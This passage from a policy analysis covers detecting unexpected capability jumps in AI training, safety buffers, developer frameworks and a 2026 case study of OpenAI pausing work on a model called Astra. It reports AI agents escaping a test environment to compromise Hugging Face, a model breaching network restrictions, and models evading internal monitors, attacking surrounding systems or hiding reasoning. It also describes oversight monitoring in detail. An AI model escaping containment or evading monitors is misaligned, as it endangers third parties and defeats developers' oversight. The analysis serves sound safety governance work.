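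Testing a checkpoint instead of the finished model also misses any changes from later training. Some developers have explored testing a nearby checkpoint thoroughly and then using automated measures to confirm that little changed afterward. In 2025 the Forum considered these techniques not yet reliable.

If the developer improves its elicitation methods halfway through a run, a skill the model already had will look like a sudden jump in capability. The alarm is false in the sense that training did not suddenly produce the skill, but the danger is real because the model has it.

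A test also stops giving warnings once models score near its maximum. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 before its release. The checkpoints scored above every human expert on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, while their results on agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive. A model that improves from 95% to 97% makes 40% fewer mistakes, but on a test with 100 questions the standard error of that 2-point gain is 2.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

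Faulty tasks can cap scores well below 100%. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could score at most 84%. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and an observer might have thought progress in programming was slowing.

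Danger can also build up steadily, as in the earlier example of a slow gain that nobody forecast. If a model gains 2 points at every test, each step on a 50-task test is only about a quarter of the standard error. Besides comparing each score with a forecast, the developer can add up the misses. A method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

total = max(0, previous total + z − 0.5)

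The total keeps falling back towards zero when scores match the forecast. If scores are typically one error above forecast, the total passes 4 after about eight tests on average, even if no single result looks alarming.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not covered. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. Tests can also miss a danger if a model deliberately underperforms, although METR judged such underperformance unlikely for GPT-5.

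### Checking whether a jump is real

The fastest check is to rerun the test on both the surprising checkpoint and the one before it, with identical prompts, tools and time limits. If the older checkpoint's score jumps too, the test has changed, not the model. Smaller gains need more reruns. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. For a 15-point gain on a test that large, one rerun is usually enough.

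On a smaller test, having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results makes the score less noisy. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, and averaging more can remove at most two-thirds of it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models take the same test, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging helps considerably. Rerunning the test doesn't correct for leaked answers, because the model can reproduce them every time. The developer should therefore also have people or another model read the transcripts for signs of cheating.

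Fresh questions are the best check for leaks. OpenAI used them when it gave Astra 20 recently disclosed browser flaws. The check takes hours if the developer has kept some questions in reserve, and much longer if it has to write them. If a checkpoint solves 45% of 100 old tasks but only 20% of 50 new ones, the gap is 3.3 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that something is wrong with the old score. The new tasks may just be harder, so the developer should also run the previous checkpoint on them.

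A continuous score shows whether the model was already improving before the jump. Heineman and colleagues used the probability that a model gives the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They divided the spread of scores among comparable models by the variation between late checkpoints of one model. Replacing the pass rate with the continuous score raised this ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These were models with 1 billion parameters, which rarely solve such problems outright.

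A jump that appears on a continuous measure can still depend heavily on the format of the test. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose score on the MMLU exam jumped after about 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and on a continuous measure. Before the jump, the model had done better on a version of the exam that scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. It had already learned some of the material, so part of the jump probably came from learning to answer with letters. Asking the same questions in a second format would have given an earlier warning.

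Testing neighbouring checkpoints takes longer, but it shows whether a high score reflects a lasting skill or luck. Averaging their results also reduces noise. When Heineman and colleagues averaged results from the last few checkpoints of their small models, their error in predicting a larger model's continuous score on GSM8K fell from 7.5% to 3.9%. Developers can test saved checkpoints from before the jump without further training, but they have to continue training to get later ones.

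Outside replication is the slowest check. SecureBio, for example, had access to the GPT-5.5 checkpoints for a week. But external testers use their own questions and software, so they can find faults that all of the developer's tests share.

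## Company rules and legal proposals that respond to jumps

If a jump survives all these checks, the developer's next steps depend mostly on how capable the checkpoint is, because nearly every published rule sets a capability level and requires safeguards or a stop when a model reaches it. A few rules apply to a large step up from the last tested model, and these usually require more tests. A gain above forecast seldom triggers any requirement by itself, even though it bears most directly on premise 2 (that the developers' understanding of the run has failed). Such a gain can still matter indirectly, through the safety buffer that a developer leaves below a threshold.

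### Testing intervals and safety buffers

A developer who tests only at intervals can't wait for a score at the capability threshold, because the model may pass it between tests. The developer therefore sets an earlier line, at which safeguards must be ready or training must stop. The distance from that line to the threshold is the buffer. It has to exceed the gain expected before the next result, plus an allowance for forecast error:

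buffer = g + k × e

Here g is the gain expected before the next result arrives, e is the typical forecast error, and k reflects how cautious the developer wants to be. If errors follow a normal distribution, a k of 1.64 leaves a 5% chance that a model just below the line will pass the threshold before the next result arrives.

Suppose a hypothetical test of exploit-building has a threshold of 60 points. The model is expected to gain 6 points between tests and another 1.5 while the testers work on the next result. Forecasts usually miss by 5 points. The buffer is therefore 7.5 + 1.64 × 5, or 15.7 points, which puts the line at 44.3. A checkpoint that scores 46 has crossed the line, although it is 14 points below the threshold.

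Testing twice as often would reduce the expected gain by 3 points, and pausing training during each test would reduce it by another 1.5. The 8.2-point allowance for error would stay the same unless forecasts over the shorter interval were also more accurate. For skills that smaller models lack, that allowance can be very large. The table keeps the same threshold and expected gain but uses the forecast errors that van Adrichem and colleagues found with and without hints, converted from median misses.

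| Forecasting method | Typical error | Buffer | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record of earlier runs | 5 | 15.7 | 44.3 |
| Curve fitted with hints | 6.5 | 18.2 | 41.8 |
| Standard curve, small models near zero | 31.5 | 59.2 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the developer would need safeguards as soon as the model scored a single point. The forecasting errors come from mathematics and expert questions, so they are only a rough guide to errors in forecasting cyberattack skills. But a developer with no record of forecasting a dangerous skill is probably closer to the last row than the first. It must either prepare safeguards before the model shows any sign of the skill or accept a much higher chance that the model will pass the threshold unnoticed.

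A surprising score can lower the line at which training stops. Suppose the 5-point error came from five earlier forecasts, and the next checkpoint scores 41 when the forecast was 26. The score is below the line of 44.3, so training could continue. But if the developer adds the 15-point miss to the record, the typical error (the square root of the average squared miss) rises to 7.6 points, the buffer grows to 20 and the line drops to 40, which puts the checkpoint over it. A score of 20 against a forecast of 5 would lower the line just as much but would not stop the run, because the model would still be far from danger. This seems a sensible way to treat surprises. It needs no separate rule about jumps, but it works only if the developer updates the buffer after every miss.

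### How company frameworks set the interval

The first company frameworks measured the interval between tests in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major breakthrough in method. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a test at every fourfold rise, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to account for better tools and further training. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test at every sixfold rise.

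Anthropic also aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model could keep training during testing, using up to 50% more effective compute.

A buffer measured in compute gives steady protection only if a given rise in compute always adds about the same amount of skill. On the curve used earlier, successive tenfold increases in compute raise a model's score from 4% to 20% and then to 45%. A fourfold increase raises the score from 4% to 12% for a weaker model, but from 20% to 35% for a stronger one. A skill that appears abruptly could use up the whole buffer in a small part of the interval. Pretraining compute is also a poor guide to what a model gains from RL.

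METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. Once a model passes certain benchmark scores, the developer must test it thoroughly, then test again after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months. Before each further round of training, the developer writes a safety case, using test results, scaling laws and transcripts to argue that the next round will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case. The developer halts training if it would go further than the approved safety case allows, or if the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities.

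The template requires safeguards, or a halt, when a developer can't find reasonably strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A checkpoint that beats its forecast does not automatically trigger a halt or end approval, but a large forecasting error could leave the developer without that evidence if it came from the scaling curve that failed.

By 2025 Anthropic had begun to time its model assessments partly by capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a full assessment when a model improved notably on automated tests in risky fields, by as much as a fourfold rise in effective compute would be expected to produce. A jump could therefore bring the assessment forward even if the model had used little additional compute. The policy described itself as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that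 kept the risk acceptable. It therefore required a stop only if a model reached a dangerous level of capability without those safeguards, not whenever a jump occurred.

OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions surprise more directly. The systems it lists for testing include updates and smaller copies of existing models that show unexpectedly large increases in capability, so the consequence of a jump is again an assessment. Without this provision, a developer might assume that the last full assessment still covered a minor update.

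METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found similar conditions for halting development in eight. These commit a company to stop if a capability of concern emerges before the right safeguards are in place. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Amazon and xAI had capability thresholds but no conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, so a model could reach one even if its abilities improved exactly as expected.

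### The frameworks in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted version 3.0 to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The part on Anthropic itself is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, and includes a procedure for external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

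Risk reports allow a company to account for surprises more flexibly than fixed thresholds do. If a company argues in its report that a model is safe because it lacks some skill, a checkpoint that suddenly has the skill undermines that conclusion, but the same jump may change little if the argument depends on tight security. This protects people sooner if the company revises its argument at once instead of waiting for the next report.

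Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research concerns the pace of progress, but a single surprising checkpoint could not cross it because the progress must be sustained and caused by AI.

OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By late September it was working on rules for the documentation it wants developers to produce before continuing any frontier RL run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that developers can soon make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its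 own complexity.

This difficulty is closely related to premise 2. An engineer can argue that a reactor is safe partly because similar reactors have behaved as predicted. A developer who has just been surprised by a checkpoint has a weaker version of that argument, and under OpenAI's proposal would have to repair it before continuing the run. A surprise could therefore stop a run even when the new skill is harmless, if the safety case relied on the failed forecast. Whether this happens in practice will depend on what the final rules require in a safety case and how often the developer must renew it during a run that lasts weeks.

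OpenAI's other checks come at fixed stages, whether or not a model's scores have risen unexpectedly. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes sealed test environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model; and protection against misuse after release.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's law

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each serious risk. The tiers must be based on capabilities, but they may also include other measures, such as a model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

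The Code also requires two things that a jump rule would need. Signatories must schedule lighter tests throughout a model's life, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If that happens much earlier than estimated, the company can measure its error against the written forecast.

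The Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Past accuracy is similar to the forecast error e in the buffer formula, so a company whose past assessments were far off should keep a wider margin. But the decision to proceed still depends on whether the risk is acceptable, and it could remain acceptable after an unexpected gain in a harmless skill.

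California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law leaves much of the content to the developer, but the developer must implement and "comply with" what it writes. A developer that included a rule about jumps would therefore be legally required to follow it. Companies could adopt a binding rule this way without a new law, but they would also have a reason to word it cautiously, since they would have to follow it even if it often raised false alarms.

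### Coordinated pausing and outside assessment

A company that stops alone may fall behind rivals that don't. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed that developers stop together. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. The developers study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or the law. Alaga and Schuett also warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work may conflict with competition law.

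A coordinated pause would start when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, even if the developer expected the failure. An unexpected jump alone would not start one. This is probably the right rule for a scheme that stops several companies at once, because a false alarm would halt the whole industry, and in the earlier calculation only 14% of alarms came from hazardous checkpoints.

In 2026 some safety researchers called for outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models. Their main worry is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model may reason openly about scheming at some point during RL but learn to hide it by the end, so a test of the finished model would come too late. The assessors would test a series of checkpoints. With more access, they would also inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions about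 anything odd it saw.

One suggested pilot would investigate sudden changes in a model's behaviour. The assessor and the developer would pick two checkpoints that are close together in training but differ markedly in some worrying tendency, such as how often the model reasons about the program scoring it. The developer would then share only the training data used between those checkpoints. Training could continue during the investigation. The same method would suit a jump in capability, since the data used between the last ordinary score and the surprising one is the natural place to look for a cause.

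Testing a checkpoint that has an unexplained new skill carries a risk, because the test may give the model the means to use that skill. Assessors can start with written questions that the model answers without tools, then have it write code that nobody runs, and only later let it work in a sealed computer system. The early tests reveal less about what the model could do as an agent, but they can show whether the later ones need stronger containment.

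### Amodei's principles

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules for legislation that would cover internal use as well as release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants developers to slow down enough to manage the risks. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

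- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed third parties test models and can block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees.
- **A speed limit:** companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
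- **Pacing:** capability thresholds block training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

The second principle could give an official the power to stop a run over a surprising checkpoint, but the halt would not be automatic. Whether the run stopped would depend on the legal standard and on how quickly the tester saw the result. Embedded evaluators could reduce that delay, since they might see a failed forecast during the run.

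The fifth principle depends on how capable a model is, as do the common limits that Pachocki proposed and Kaplan responded to. An unexpected jump would still make a block more likely, because the company would have had less time to improve its safeguards.

### Waiting periods

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with little human guidance. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the wait is an experiment that applies after the company trains each model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models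 more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers may still use it.

A model that advances the frontier has to wait even if it performs exactly as forecast. A smaller model that beats its forecast by a wide margin is exempt if it stays behind the frontier. The waiting period also starts after training, so a surprise in the middle of a run would not interrupt training.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as a planned precaution rather than a response to a jump. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This shows that a developer can get useful safety work out of a delay, although six weeks is long in a race where, as Amodei wrote,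 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the forecasting model is roughly right, his 14-day waiting period would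 provide only a small part of that time.

That objection is serious if the wait is meant to slow AI, but less so if it is meant to allow time for testing. A wait for testing has to last longer than the tests. Fourteen days would be enough for many of the bottleneck assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but would not have covered the 25 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its confirmation that the model had reached the Critical level. The 60 days that Amodei recommends would have been more than enough.

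*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) comes closest to proposing a rule triggered by capability jumps. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies a checkpoint's exact parameters. The company could then use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing during a minimum waiting period, which might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints, even a half-trained one, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below an absolute capability threshold would be exempt, and the auditor could allow early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency.

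Comparing a new model with the last one to complete its wait is a good choice, because slow gains add up until they trigger the rule. The rule would apply whether or not the developer had forecast the gain. A surprise in one narrow skill might not trigger it, depending on how the law defined "substantially more capable", which is the hardest part of the proposal to write. A developer could also dispute the measurement, so annawang suggests penalizing developers that wrongly claim a model is not covered.

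Training could continue throughout the wait. annawang considered blocking the next checkpoint as well but rejected this because developers would have an incentive to take fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would accumulate unused during the delay. Any rule that halts a run after a surprising test creates the same incentive, because a developer can avoid surprises by testing less often. A halt rule would therefore also need to set the testing interval.

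The proposal's exemption for training leaves a gap in RL. Further training of a checkpoint's own parameters does not count as internal use, even though a model in RL may be running code and using tools. If a checkpoint unexpectedly learned to break out of its test environment, the wait would stop the company's researchers from using it, but the model would still be given new tasks in training.

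## OpenAI's August 2026 pause over an unreleased model

OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra and other unreleased models, is the closest real case to a halt over a surprising checkpoint. The company gave three reasons, only one of which concerned Astra's capabilities.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to Astra's release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what else could resume.

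Axios reported that in the first week of August, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". That same week, internal tests of Astra, an unreleased model, showed large advances in programming and cyberattack capabilities. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls.

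On August 18, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, confirmed on September 1 that Astra was at the Critical level, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

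The two-week pause seems to have ended by August 18, so it would have begun by August 4, at least three days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In September, OpenAI described the pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Early results from Astra may also have influenced the decision, but the August 7 announcement can't have caused it.

### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels for cyberattack. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks for attackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at this level.

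The Critical level is for unprecedented threats. In brief, a model reaches it either by building zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or by carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI was concerned that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's own computers are at risk even if it never releases the model, so the framework requires safeguards against Critical risks during development.

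The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at this level until it has specified strong enough safeguards and security standards. Development can then continue under adequate safeguards, which explains why press reports disagreed about whether the framework required a pause or a slowdown. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

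It is debatable whether the halt clause applied on August 7, when OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical capability. The framework does require extra safeguards during development for a model that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level. A score far above a low forecast triggers these safeguards only if it brings the model near the threshold. By the time OpenAI confirmed Astra's level on September 1, it had put new requirements in place and restarted its largest RL run.

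To judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then weighs all the evidence rather than relying on any single score, and can ask for deeper tests by experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

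### What continued, and under what monitoring

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study its models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment (that the models act as their developers intend) before starting the large run. Some training and testing of Astra itself already met the new security requirements and continued. Engineers moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

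The new systems isolate any program that runs code written by a model. OpenAI designed them so that a model breaking out of one workload still cannot reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that an attacker might exploit and began using its own models to simulate attacks on the boundaries.

Before August, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents and frontier RL runs, but not every training run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

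If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a small version of a rule that keeps a run stopped until someone can argue that it is safe, but it is triggered by the model's behavior rather than its scores. A dangerous activity could still continue for about an hour after the first flag.

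After August 7, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitored workloads use roughly 20% more computing power. A company worried about falling behind may find that increase easier to accept than an open-ended halt.

The monitoring relies partly on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. But it seemed less inclined than Sol to misbehave. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried in 56% of attempts to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did.

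### The three grounds and the measures that answered them

In its August 18 statement, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident, the preliminary evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research. The table lists the main reason for each measure.

| Measure | Main ground |
|---|---|
| Stopping models that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in |
| Two-week pause in RL on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in |
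| Stopping Astra workloads until they met stricter security requirements | Evidence about Astra's cyber skills |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | Evidence about Astra's cyber skills |
| Delaying the largest RL run | Fast research progress, with the other two |

The last row is partly an inference, because OpenAI did not give a single ground for the delay. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, and later explained that the runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra. A concern about models that did not yet exist fits the third ground best. It is also unclear whether the large run had begun. OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. If the run had not begun, a checkpoint from it could not have prompted the delay.

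Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the slowdown by writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also told Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's stated case for the pause rested on premises 3 and 4 of the argument for halting (that the capability could cause severe harm, and that continuing was riskier than stopping). It did not need premise 2, that the developers' understanding of the run had failed. The tests may well have surprised people inside the company, but OpenAI did not cite a departure from forecast as a reason. Its August statements mention neither a predicted score for Astra nor a result from an earlier checkpoint, and the comparison it published in September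 was with GPT-5.6 Sol, a finished model.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time because a research model found a gap in its network restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed, so OpenAI stopped because of a containment failure rather than a test score.

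### Whether the early signal was right

OpenAI's further tests supported its first warning. Astra succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which is strong evidence that it had a dangerous skill. However, the first Critical condition requires "many" systems, and it is not clear that two are enough. The designation therefore depended partly on judgement, as the framework allows.

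*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets. Its average success rate on short tasks testing this skill was 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This suggests that the skill was less dependable than the word "Critical" might imply, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, because one team's failure to get a model to carry out an attack is weaker evidence than another team's success.

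AISI supplied the most demanding outside test in December, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. A model starts on a machine with access to the network but no login credentials. It must take control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering a stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI did not plant a route for the model to find, although it had done so in The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April.

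AISI found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, excluding a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 12 of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is about 74%. Counting only successful runs can make such a change look more abrupt than it was, and AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

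The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI concluded the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition that a model can devise new attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal.

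A setup error weakens the evidence for that condition, which is about carrying out an attack from end to end. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on its edge. In effect, they started with a foothold inside the network. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately in the next version.

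Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, one of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and no security staff were watching. The lack of security staff may matter a lot, because Irregular found GPT-6 Astra almost no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%. But AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them.

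Only the GPT-6 Astra result bears directly on the August warning, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model. GPT-6 Astra may also have improved between the early August tests and the version AISI received. But OpenAI's own expert tests and a test designed independently by AISI, a government body, now support the warning. The early signal was very probably right about the kind of danger and roughly right about its level.

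The result surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had also repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year. The result is closer to a gain above forecast than anything OpenAI described in August, but AISI published it only after OpenAI had released both models.

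### How far one case can be generalized

One correct alarm is weak evidence about how often such alarms are correct. The 95% Wilson interval for one success in one case runs from 21% to 100%. OpenAI has not published a list of occasions when early tests looked alarming but the model turned out to be safe, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-alarm rate. The alarm also did not rest on a failed forecast, so even many alarms like it would be poor evidence for a rule about jumps.

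The case shows the value of acting on preliminary results. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra 25 days before it was sure of the model's capability level, mostly by limiting use and without stopping all of Astra's training. If it had waited for confirmation, a model able to break into hardened systems would have been under weaker security for those weeks.

It is much harder to say whether the slowdown prevented any harm, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if OpenAI had carried on as before. Astra behaved better in the tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, but that does not settle the question, because OpenAI credits Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining. The company says the security work caused great cost and delay to its frontier research, but has given no figure to weigh against the benefit.

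Anthropic was in a similar position but had said on August 14 that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards instead of accepting a fixed delay. OpenAI roughly did this with its largest run, which restarted only after new requirements were in place. But OpenAI wrote those requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

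## Whether a jump justifies stopping at once

Astra's gains were in cyberattack, so OpenAI did not have to infer a dangerous skill from a harmless one. Many unexpected gains will be less direct evidence of danger. If a checkpoint unexpectedly excels at mathematics, premise 3 (that the capability gained, or others likely to have come with it, could cause severe harm) holds only if abilities tend to emerge together. Even then, stopping makes sense only if the reduction in danger outweighs the drawbacks of delay.

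### From one skill to others

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores among 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks studied.

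Much of this agreement comes from differences in release date. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on nearly every test, even when the tests measure unrelated skills. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations between benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates, and Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. But a developer already expects later checkpoints to be better, so premise 3 depends on whether a model that beats its forecast on one skill tends to beat its forecast on another.

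Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of r, and release date explains a share s of the variation in each. The correlation left after allowing for date is

(r − s) / (1 − s)

With Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 and a share of one half, this comes to 0.58. The figure is rough because it applies a result about the main factor to single benchmarks, and a result about finished models to checkpoints. Assuming normally distributed errors, the table shows what different correlations would imply for a checkpoint that scores three forecast errors above its forecast in a harmless skill.

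| Correlation between surprises | Expected gain above forecast in a dangerous skill, in forecast errors | Chance that this gain exceeds two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 8% |
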